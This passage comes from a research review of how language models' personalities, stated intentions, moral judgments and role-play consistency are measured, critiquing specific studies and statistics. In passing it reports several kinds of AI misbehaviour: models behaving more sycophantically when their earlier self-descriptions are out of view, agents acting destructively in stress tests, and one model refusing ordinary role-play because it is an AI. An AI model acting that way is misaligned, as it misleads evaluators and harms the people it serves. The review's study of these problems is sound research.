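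The evidence for this exception is fairly weak. The confidence interval for the correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a relationship of that size. Analysing each request separately gives somewhat better support, since 13 of the 20 correlations are positive.

### Agreement with model judges

On Responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings, although people and model judges largely agreed. A researcher who had used only model judges might have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked.

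Questionnaire answers and a judge model's ratings may agree because the models had similar training. Training could lead a model to describe itself the way a good assistant is expected to sound, and lead the judge to reward replies that sound that way. The two measures could then agree without either being a good guide to what people see. Using several judges would not help if they all had the same bias. Contreras found that the link remained after allowing for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

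Differences in general ability could also produce this pattern. Weaker models may both agree with contradictory statements and write more generic replies, which would link low Responsiveness scores to low ratings from judges. The study did not test this. Its evidence for a special link between self-reports and judges' ratings is also modest. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.04), but would not be after correcting for testing five factors.

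Model judges can still be useful for rating behaviour. They agreed well with people about Guardedness, and even more closely when Contreras compared ratings of the same 300 replies. But their Verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges were largely measuring length. Before using a judge to validate a questionnaire, researchers need to compare its ratings with human ratings of the same trait.

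### Asking about a specific intention

Psychologists have long known that broad traits predict single acts poorly. According to Icek Ajzen's *Theory of Planned Behavior* (1991), a person's intention to perform an act predicts it better. That intention depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. In studies of people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

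Kocielnik and colleagues adapted this approach to 11 models and four tasks:

- *Risk-taking*: the model decides how many cards to turn over in a game where each card may bring a gain or a loss.
- *Sycophancy*: the model answers a moral dilemma, reads a conflicting opinion and answers again. The score is how often it changes its answer.
- *Honesty*: the model answers factual questions, states its confidence and then reconsiders that confidence.
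- *Implicit bias*: the model takes a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly it connects social groups with stereotypes.

For each task, the questionnaire asked about two policies. In the sycophancy task, these were using independent judgment and deferring when uncertain. The researchers tested each model on both policies under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which gave 54 observations per task. They then scored how well the model's behaviour fitted each policy and correlated these scores with its questionnaire answers.

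They calculated the correlations within each model to test whether its behaviour follows its stated intentions as the set-up changes. Contreras tested whether differences in behaviour between models match their self-descriptions, and an instrument could pass one test but fail the other.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, questionnaire scores for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, which is within the range found in people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. The traits that predicted behaviour best had average correlations of 0.06 to 0.07, and only three of 88 individual correlations were statistically significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Unreliable scores probably don't explain this, because when the researchers assigned personas, the Big Five scales were about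 as internally consistent as in people and still did not predict behaviour.

Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The questions about intentions, unlike the Big Five questions, name a policy that bears directly on the coming task. The models tended to adopt that policy after answering questions about it, although nobody told them to follow it. Asking about intentions may therefore have partly caused the behaviour that the answers seemed to predict.

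### A disposition, or a visible earlier answer

Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings but put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the model could no longer see its earlier answers. If the model has a stable disposition, its answers and behaviour should still be related. The last column below shows how closely its behaviour in the separate conversations matched its behaviour when both parts shared one conversation.

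| Task (what the questionnaire measured) | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between stated intentions and behaviour disappeared in a fresh conversation, because the models' behaviour changed while their stated intentions stayed much the same. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in to the other opinion when their statements about independence were visible, but they gave in most of the time in a fresh conversation. A safety test that asks a model about its independence just before measuring its sycophancy could therefore make the model look much less sycophantic than it is in use.

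Another check casts doubt on the sycophancy result even within one conversation. For each combination of settings, the researchers subtracted the answers and behaviour under one policy from those under the opposite policy. If intentions guide behaviour, a larger difference in answers should go with a larger difference in behaviour. The correlation for risk-taking rose from 0.22 to 0.46, but for sycophancy it was −0.02.

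Honesty is the best candidate for a disposition, since most of its correlation remained in separate conversations. But that is largely due to three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose correlations there were between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the others had correlations of 0.15 or less. The check with opposite policies doesn't work for honesty, because its two policies, stating well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, are not opposites.

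Correlations as high as 0.97 may also arise when a model's preference and behaviour never vary. If a model always keeps its confidence stable and always rates the "stable" policy above the "calibrated" one, half of its 54 observations combine a high rating with a good fit, and the other half combine a low rating with a poor fit. The correlation is then close to 1. The match between preference and behaviour might reflect some self-knowledge, but it is a single match that could easily be a coincidence, and spreading it over 54 observations makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

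The same arithmetic could account for the negative correlations on implicit bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the models to people who try to suppress a prejudice and show it more strongly as a result. But the models' associations hardly changed between conversations. If a model always gives stereotyped associations and always endorses the unbiased policy more than the intuitive one, the correlation must be negative, even without any suppression.

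Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. The researchers then gave each model one of 30 character descriptions to test whether a firmer identity would strengthen the link. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of comparisons, but none of the other nine models gained a reliable link with behaviour. The results suggest that a model's stated intention affects its behaviour mostly as part of the prompt, though honesty in a few models may be an exception.

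### Tasks that researchers first tried on people

A questionnaire may also correlate weakly with a task because the task doesn't bring out the trait. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *ActTraitBench* by trying out their tasks on Chinese-speaking volunteers. They kept 11 tasks in which people's behaviour correlated with their scores on the matching part of the BFI-2, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54 based on 47 or 94 people per task. Because they revised or replaced tasks that failed, some of the tasks they kept may have passed partly by luck.

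In each task, the respondent chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 turns the number and explanation into a trait score from 1 to 5. Its score was within one point of the typical human rater's for 98.5% of a sample of 200 responses. The researchers then replace each score with the human score at the same percentile, so that the spread of scores matches that of humans.

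Their measure of inconsistency is the average squared difference between self-report and behaviour over the five traits:

gap = [(K₁ − D₁)² + … + (K₅ − D₅)²] / 5,

where K is the questionnaire score for a trait and D is the score from the tasks. They average this over three runs. People had a gap of 0.445, and 11 of the 14 models had a larger one, up to 2.17 for MiniMax M2.5. GLM-5 scored 1.08 on Neuroticism in the questionnaire and 3.39 in the tasks, and that one trait accounts for about three-fifths of its total gap.

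A small gap between questionnaire and task scores is not necessarily a sign of self-knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had the smallest gap, and its scores were mostly near the middle of the scale on both. A large gap may come mainly from a flattering self-description, which would matter little if the questionnaire still ranked the models in the right order. The average scores published by Yang and colleagues do not suggest that it did. Across the 14 models, the correlation between questionnaire and task scores is about −0.4 for Neuroticism and −0.1 for Agreeableness. With so few models, either true correlation could be zero or slightly positive, but neither result is evidence that the questionnaire predicts behaviour in the tasks.

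The researchers also told the models to play characters who were high on a trait (a target score of 4) or low on it (a target score of 2). For 12 of the 14 models, the questionnaire scores were closer to the targets than the task scores were. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed the targets by an average of 0.31 points on the questionnaire and 0.54 on the tasks. Some of this difference is to be expected, because people's task scores correlate only moderately with their self-reports. A person who scores 4 on a questionnaire won't usually score exactly 4 on a task.

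Yang and colleagues then asked the models to write down their traits, decide which ones mattered in the situation and plan a consistent action before choosing. This reduced the gap in 12 of 13 models, from an average of 1.13 to 0.89. In a comparison on seven models, a simple reminder of the persona produced most of the same reduction. As in the experiments on intentions, behaviour came closer to the self-description when that description was in view.

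The size of the improvement is uncertain because this experiment used one run per model, and the gap can vary a lot. DeepSeek V3.1 started with a gap of 1.86 here, compared with 0.75 in the main results, a difference larger than the improvement in any model. The tasks also do not observe real conduct, because a model's answer about how many points it would give away, and why, is still partly a self-description.

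### Ratings of what models write

If self-reports are poor guides to behaviour, a researcher can instead rate a model's replies, provided they come from ordinary tasks. The raters in the Mainz University study judged self-descriptions, which may give a different impression from the model's replies when it helps someone with a tax form.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, rates conduct on a much larger scale. A language model judged whether ten models showed particular good or bad behaviours in 48,540 conversations with simulated users. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did especially badly at supporting users' own learning, where they avoided the undesirable behaviours only 16.3% of the time. A questionnaire might well miss a weakness like that,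 since a model that does people's homework can still describe itself as helpful.

The majority view of human experts matched the judge's verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Chance would produce some of these matches. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and the reported value of 0.667 implies that about half the verdicts would have matched by chance. The judge is therefore useful but makes a fair number of mistakes, and they matter most if they favour particular models. A judge that rewards length, for instance, would consistently overrate a talkative model, and adding more conversations would not correct the error.

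Ratings like these can measure how often a model did something in a given set of conversations, but they are not enough to show that the behaviour belongs to a persona. The rankings in ImpactBench shifted with the choice of benchmark, the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each behaviour, so a model's average may be a poor predictor of how it will treat a particular user. A low rating for warmth could come from a cold character, an instruction to be brief or requests that gave the model little chance to be warm. To separate these explanations, a researcher can keep the model and its instructions fixed, vary the requests, and check whether ratings from one set of conversations predict ratings from another. The same check would work for a questionnaire, though ratings have the advantage of being based on something the model has done.

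## Moral vignettes

A *moral vignette* is a short story that gives the model an act to judge or a dilemma to resolve. The model doesn't have to describe itself, so a vignette avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. Researchers can also test conflicts between values, such as loyalty and fairness, that rarely arise in a chatbot's everyday work. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, found that models tend to avoid harm and favour fairness in moral tests, but warned that such results don't necessarily mean that a model has stable moral beliefs. Several studies from 2026 test that stability directly.

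### Rating, choosing and assigning blame

In the simplest design, the respondent rates how wrong a single act is. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, are single sentences about someone who breaks one moral principle. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, a coach celebrates with the opposing team after it wins. On a five-point scale of wrongness, people rated the traps 3.6 on average and the coach's celebration 1.8. Researchers can average the ratings for each principle and compare the resulting profile with scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is based on the same theory. But a model that tends to choose high numbers will look strict about everything, as it would on the questionnaire.

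Making the respondent choose between values removes that problem. Researchers can show two of these sentences together and ask which act is worse, or write a longer dilemma. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao et al., 2026) describes a pesticide dealer whose products are poisoning the local rivers. The government is about to ban the products, but the dealer's customers, father and competitors all oppose a switch to safer methods.

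Other researchers use conflicts that people have posted online. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. In one post, the narrator's girlfriend asks for a cup of Earl Grey, although caffeine often makes her anxious. The narrator asks if she is sure, and she feels judged. The model has to blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or reply that it needs more information. Posts like this are realistic, but they usually involve several values, so the verdict alone doesn't show which of them led to it.

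### How choices become a ranking

A set of choices between values yields a ranking only if the choices are consistent with one another. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice of military targets. Striking target A will make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B will destroy an ally's tank, and striking C will destroy a temple. Suppose a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and A worse than C. A is judged worse in two comparisons, B in one and C in none, so the ranking from worst to least bad is A, B, C.

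Now suppose the model judges C worse than A and leaves its other two answers unchanged. Each target then wins one comparison. If u stands for how wrong a strike is, the three judgments require

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which is impossible. No ranking exists, however sensible the model's explanation of each choice may be. The choices violate *transitivity*, the rule that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must be worse than C.

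A model's choices are partly random, so a test of transitivity has to work with probabilities. The figures below are invented.

| Judgment | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B is worse than C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A is worse than C | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Wasson and colleagues use three tests:

- *Weak utility*: one ranking matches the more likely choice in every pair. Model 1 passes, with the ranking A, B, C. Model 2 fails, because it usually judges C worse than A.
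- *High certainty*: one ranking matches every pair with a probability of at least 0.9. Both models fail.
- *Random utility*: the probabilities could come from a model that draws one of several rankings at random for each choice. With three options, P(A worse than B) + P(B worse than C) − P(A worse than C) must lie between 0 and 1. Model 1 gets 0.6 and passes, while model 2 gets 1.1 and fails.

A model can fail the weak test and still pass the random one. If it used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB (each from worst to best) equally often, it would rank A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each two-thirds of the time. Its usual choices would form a cycle even though each one came from a consistent ranking.

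### Testing whether models have a ranking

In November 2026, Wasson and colleagues reported the results of these tests for GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used the Moral Foundations Vignettes to represent seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers prepared six versions of each pair, from the most severe acts to the mildest, and showed every pair in both orders. Each model therefore produced 12 sets of 21 choices, or 60 sets for the five models. The models answered "1" or "2" without reasoning first, and the researchers read off the probability of each digit. (Claude was not in the study because Anthropic does not provide these probabilities.)

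Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak test, 13 passed the random utility test and eight passed the high-certainty test. GPT-5.2 did best. It passed the weak test in 10 of its 12 sets and had six of the eight high-certainty passes.

The models' choices are far from arbitrary, although these figures look poor for a moral adviser. There are about 2.1 million ways to decide 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a ranking 0.24% of the time, compared with 60% for these models.

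More seriously, the rankings often depended on which act came first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. With the most severe acts, 20 of Grok's 21 choices flipped, almost reversing its ranking. In those 20 pairs, Grok must have favoured the same digit both times, whichever act it stood for. Both sets of choices still passed the weak transitivity test, because a reversed ranking is also a ranking. Passing a transitivity test therefore doesn't show that a model is comparing the acts.

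When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking. These rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. The researchers call these rankings an artifact of averaging. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the individual sets, though GPT-5.2's matches its choices in one of the six severity blocks.

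"Artifact" may be slightly too strong a word. Averaging the two orders is a standard way to cancel a preference for one position, and what remains could be a weak but real response to the acts. The average may describe a model's overall leaning but predict individual decisions poorly.

It is also unclear whether the averaged rankings reflect a model's values. In every severity block, people had rated the physical harm as worse than the disloyalty. One block pairs the cat traps (3.6) with an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (2.8). A model could choose the traps because that particular act is worse, even if it doesn't rank physical care above loyalty in general.

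### Telling the same story differently

Rewriting a story might change something morally important, which swapping two options does not, so a changed verdict is harder to interpret after a rewrite. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit 2,939 Reddit posts in 11 ways. They then collected 129,156 judgments of the edited posts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, and compared each judgment with that model's usual verdict on the original post.

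| Change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None (three runs of the original) | | 8.3% had at least one different verdict |
| Surface edits | adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive additions | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| First-person rewrite | "AITA" becomes "Am I at fault" | 21.3% |
| Third-person rewrite | the narrator becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

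Surface edits had no more effect than asking again. The two rewrites, which the researchers call point-of-view changes, had a much larger one: 37.9% of the dilemmas withstood the surface edits but flipped under a change in point of view. (Each dilemma had two rewritten versions and therefore more than one chance to flip, which helps to explain why this share is higher than the flip rates in the table.)

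Point of view may not be the main cause, however. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite mostly removed the forum's slang, and it still changed 21.3% of verdicts. Moving to the third person added only six percentage points. The instructions also differed. For the original posts, the prompt described the model as "a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas" and offered the forum's own labels, such as "Not the Asshole". For the rewritten posts, the model had to give "a clear judgment" using labels such as "in the wrong". Calling someone an asshole is a harsher and vaguer accusation than saying they were in the wrong, so a careful human judge might also answer the two questions differently.

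Some of the persuasive additions also give a reader a good reason to reconsider. In one, the narrator admits to having behaved this way before, which is evidence about their conduct. The tea story is less clear. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the narrator's closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. The events are the same, but someone who shows no doubt after upsetting a partner may seem less considerate than someone who asks whether they were wrong. In general, self-justification made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator, whereas simple flattery of the user would make them less likely to.

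Verdicts changed most often in cases that people would also find difficult. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. Inconsistent verdicts from a model on the unedited story also helped to predict which verdicts would change. The overall rate at which verdicts change therefore depends heavily on how many difficult cases the researchers include.

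### What a required verdict hides

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the procedure without changing the story. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict on 100 unedited posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. They conclude that procedure matters more than content, but the comparison is uneven because these posts came from a sample with equal numbers of each kind of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts were of the most stable kind, so the smaller sample had a larger share of cases whose verdicts change easily.

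Removing the instructions altogether had too large an effect for this to explain. When the models saw only the post, they mostly offered support and practical advice. The share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of replies gave no verdict. Another model sorted these replies into categories, and it overused the "no verdict" category. In a check on a small sample, it put 40% of replies there, while two people put 15% and 19% there. The true share without a verdict may therefore be well below 21%, but the models clearly blamed narrators much less when nobody asked them to judge.

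A prompt that calls the model a tool for moral evaluation gives it something like a role, so its verdicts may describe that role better than they describe the Assistant that people consult about their relationships. Forced choices can hide this difference. Wasson and colleagues told the models to reply with only a number, and the probability that Gemini would answer "Both" or "Neither" never exceeded 0.074%. That shows how well Gemini follows formatting instructions, but it doesn't show that Gemini had a preference in every pair.

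Free answers avoid this, but then someone has to score them. Hao and colleagues released D2VBench in July 2026, with 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese based on 158 value concepts. Eight models explained in their own words what they would do. Two judge models, one of which (GLM-4.6) was also among the eight being tested, matched each answer to one or more of four possible actions and counted how many of the reasons listed for that action the answer contained. Each action has about 13 listed reasons. The score for one action is

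100 × (reasons covered) / (reasons listed),

and the final score is an average over the matched actions, in which the action that human annotators considered most ethical counts 1.5 times. Suppose an answer matches the preferred action, with 9 of its 13 reasons, and one other action, with 6 of 13. The two scores are 69.2 and 46.2, and the final score is (1.5 × 69.2 + 46.2) / 2.5 = 60.

GPT-5.1 had the highest average score, about 65.6, and Doubao Seed 1.6 had the lowest, about 55.5. A high score mainly indicates a thorough answer, which is useful in an adviser, but it shows little about which values a model puts first. An answer that matched only an action the annotators liked less would score 69.2 if it covered 9 of that action's 13 reasons, which is more than the answer in the example scored.

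Answers that matched none of the four actions, which a multiple-choice test would miss, made up only 0.5% to 1.5% of each model's answers. Hao and colleagues read 100 of them and found that 62 referred the problem to formal channels such as the police or the courts, while the other 38 offered general moral statements without a usable plan. So a model rarely avoids the dilemma completely when it can freely say what it would do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's higher figure may partly reflect a model's reluctance to blame the person it is talking to.

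### Consistency within one moral theory

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested whether models are consistent within a single moral theory, since people who hold different theories can reasonably disagree about a dilemma. For each of four scenarios, the researchers wrote nine questions, three each from the viewpoints of duty, consequences and virtue. Three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) each answered all 36 questions, giving 108 answers. With help from Gemini, the researchers translated the answers into formal logic and looked for conflicts between answers to questions from the same viewpoint.

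The paper, published in August 2026, reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from seven of nine pairs of answers about one scenario, in which a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child tells her he is at the shop. Across the study, the published tables add up to 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even some of those 19 are doubtful. In one pair, Llama first answered that the morality of the lie depended on motives and consequences, and then that it depended on weighing honesty against protecting the mother, with long-term consequences in mind. The researchers count this as a conflict because the two conditions differ, but a person could easily accept both.

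Llama's answers disagree more clearly in another pair of questions, about a library manager with limited funds. In one question, small rural branches would gain the most from the money, and Llama endorsed spreading it evenly. In the other, an even split would reduce library use across the city, and Llama allowed that favouring the busiest branches might be justified. Someone who cares only about consequences *should* respond to that difference. To show inconsistency, the questions would have to keep the stated consequences the same and vary only the wording.

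### Stated principles and concrete judgments

If a model has values that guide its judgments, its answers to a questionnaire should help to predict its answers to vignettes. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* by giving the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not produce valid answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the result as a gap between the models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments. For instance, a model with such a gap might call respect for authority highly relevant to right and wrong but see little harm in a teenager ignoring her parents' curfew.

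Nunes and colleagues described this as hypocrisy, which suggests that the model has principles and fails to live up to them. But the questionnaire may be flawed. If its scores mostly reflect a tendency to choose high numbers, the model may not have those principles.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026) is a larger comparison that included people. It uses 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts seeking advice. Each question offers four actions that express different values from Schwartz's list of ten, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, answered these questions and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. So did 55 Americans, each of whom saw a small selection of the scenarios. Eight failed the attention checks, which left 47.

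The researchers built two profiles of each respondent, one from the questionnaire and one from how often the respondent chose each value in the scenarios. The two profiles correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation rests on only ten values, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 means little. Since people showed almost the same mismatch, it can't be good evidence of a defect peculiar to language models. The two instruments may measure different things, such as how much someone cares about achievement in general and whether they think the ambitious option is good advice for a particular stranger.

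When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the matching action, the models were right 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell slightly when the models had to answer as a person who held that value. The largest drop was 3.9 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Misreading the options therefore explains little of the mismatch.

The ten models' scenario profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, whereas correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues suggest that training has given models from different companies the same values. But most of the model profiles are averages of 75,000 answers, while each person's averages about 107, so chance makes the people look more different from one another than they are. The people's average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the models'. This may be because the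 actions written for some values were usually better advice, in which case almost any sensible respondent would produce the same profile after enough questions. As with the averaged rankings of Wasson and colleagues, agreement between the averages doesn't show that the models would make the same choice in a given case.

Vignettes are closer to behaviour than questionnaires, but choosing an action in a story is still different from taking it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes stress tests in which models that did well on tests of moral judgment acted destructively when they worked as agents with conflicting goals.

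### Similar reasons for different dilemmas

A model's explanations could help show whether it is weighing the details of a case. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 explanations from 13 models. They used six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the story of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Some prompts asked for a direct answer, some for step-by-step reasoning and some for the answer a moral philosopher would give.

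Judge models placed each explanation on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through keeping to society's rules (stage 4), to abstract universal principles (stage 6). The judges put 86% of the explanations in stages 5 and 6, where about 20% of people are, according to the paper. The average stage for each dilemma ranged only from 5.28, for a story about stolen food, to 5.61, for the trolley problem, and the type of prompt made no statistically significant difference.

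Kasat and colleagues found that the stage of the explanations hardly changed across dilemmas, but this does not make the explanations "logically indistinguishable", as they claim. Two explanations can both appeal to universal principles while one is about the right to life and the other about the duty to keep a promise. Scores so close to the top of a six-point scale also have little room to differ, and the judge models may share a bias toward elevated language with the models they assessed. Still, the result shows that a model's moral vocabulary is a poor way to tell whether it has responded to the details of a story.

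Some models also gave reasons that did not match their choices. The mismatch was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, whose explanations were at stage 5 or 6 while the researchers placed their choices at stage 3 or 4. Overall, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). The mismatch is hard to assess because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug. A more direct check would change a fact that the explanation relies on and see whether the choice changes too. For example, if a model's explanation is that Heinz may steal the drug because his wife will otherwise die, the model should be less likely to choose theft when another treatment is available.

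### Familiar stories

The Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem appear in many textbooks, and the Moral Foundations Vignettes have been public since 2015. A model's training data may include both these stories and the usual answers to them, so a sensible response could be closer to recall than to judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried to reduce this risk by using posts from the first three months of 2025. Huang and colleagues used posts from as far back as 2020, and the models may well have been trained on some of them, along with other users' replies.

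MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and colleagues (2025) that suggest the choice of vignettes greatly affects the results. On vignettes from published collections, models generally did better than people without training in ethics, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher than they did on four of five measures. On new scenarios that surrounded the morally important facts with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much worse at identifying the important facts in these scenarios than in the published vignettes.

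The new scenarios were both unfamiliar and more cluttered, so either difference could have caused the decline. A standard vignette, such as a sentence about a boy trapping cats, contains little except the thing to be judged, while users' accounts of their own problems are seldom so tidy. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by writing new stories in the bare style of the old ones and adding irrelevant detail to the familiar ones. If models did well on the new, bare stories, the decline would be less likely to come from their having memorized the old vignettes and more likely to come from difficulty picking out what matters.

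## Staying in character across conversations and tasks

In most of the tests so far, the model spoke for itself or judged other people's behaviour. In role-play tests, researchers assign it a character and check whether it keeps to that character over many questions. They call this consistency, but use the word for four different things. Suppose a model has to play a shy, retired school librarian with two children.

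| Kind of consistency | Example of a failure | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the description | The librarian loves loud parties | A judge compares her answers with the description |
| Not contradicting oneself | She says she has no children | A judge looks for conflicts with earlier answers |
| Giving the same answer again | Her birth year changes | They repeat the question and count the matches |
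| Staying the same across tasks | She is shy in a questionnaire and outgoing in an essay | They infer the trait from each task and compare |

Persona fidelity is how well a model's behavior matches the description of its character. A model can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. If the librarian is equally loud in every answer and every task, her behavior is consistent but doesn't match her description. If she replies "I'd rather not say" to everything, she never contradicts herself, but she shows little character to measure.

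### Interviewing a character

Questionnaires are a weak test of whether a model stays in character, because it can choose the right ratings and then behave differently. In *InCharacter*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) instead interviewed models playing 32 characters, using open questions adapted from the items of 14 psychological scales. A second language model scored the answers, either by converting each one into an option on the original scale or by rating a whole trait, as a psychologist might after an interview.

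*InCharacter* also needed correct personality labels for each character. For two of the tests, it takes them from the Personality Database, a website where fans classify characters. People who knew the characters supplied the rest. The best role-playing systems matched these labels 80.7% of the time. This figure measures agreement with fans' impressions, which the models may have read during training. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) proposes benchmarks with anonymous characters, which should make it harder for a model to rely on what it remembers about a famous name.

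*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 personas that GPT-4o invented. For each persona, GPT-4o also chose suitable settings and wrote 50 questions. A cowboy, for instance, might have to say what he would do if he ran out of water in the desert. The questions cover five tasks: choosing an action, justifying an action, speaking in a fitting style, sticking to the description and avoiding toxic replies. Two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, score each answer from 1 to 5, using a sample answer for each score.

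Eight of the ten models scored between 4.36 and 4.51 overall, and GPT-4.1 tied with the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily better at role-play. But such similar scores could mean that the judges missed real differences. When five people scored 1,500 replies from three older models, their overall scores correlated with the judges' at about 0.75. In one case, the judges gave three models 4.0 to 4.5 for playing a young London writer describing an artwork. People gave them 2.0 to 3.0 because only one used any British expressions and none wrote with much sophistication.

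The overall score also mixes fidelity to the character with good behaviour, because one of the five tasks rewards inoffensive answers whatever the character is like. Claude 3 Haiku often refused to play a role on the grounds that it was an AI. It scored only 2.47 for justifying actions in character, but 4.94 for avoiding toxicity.

Some later tests are more detailed. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025), GPT-4o scores each sentence separately, so a single lapse in a long reply still affects the result. *PersonaArena* (2026) places the character in a simulated scene with other characters. Three models act as judges, and a fourth settles large disagreements.

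### Looking for contradictions

These methods mostly treat each answer on its own. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, test whether a character's answers fit together, using a procedure based on a CIA report about interrogation by the Hungarian secret police. An interviewer model asks the character ten questions about matters such as age, work and family, then 40 more, each building on earlier answers. For example, if the character claims to have taught a certain course at Berkeley, the interviewer looks the course up online, asks whether the course it found is the one the character meant, and then asks whether the job is full-time. At the end, it repeats the first ten questions.

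Sometimes a character's answers can't all be true, even though any two of them could be. One character named a spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the year of the wedding.

To stop characters from scoring well by dodging questions, Kim and colleagues combine two rates. If N is the share of turns without a contradiction and C is the share of turns with a substantive answer, then

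internal consistency = 2CN / (C + N).

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low. The researchers tested ten characters from each of eight role-playing systems, and also asked 63 people the questions, who answered as themselves. The table below shows the results for people and five of the systems. For the last column, the researchers ran a further test, asking the first ten questions again in a new conversation.

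| Group | No contradiction (N) | Substantive answer (C) | Internal consistency | Same answers in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | not tested |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

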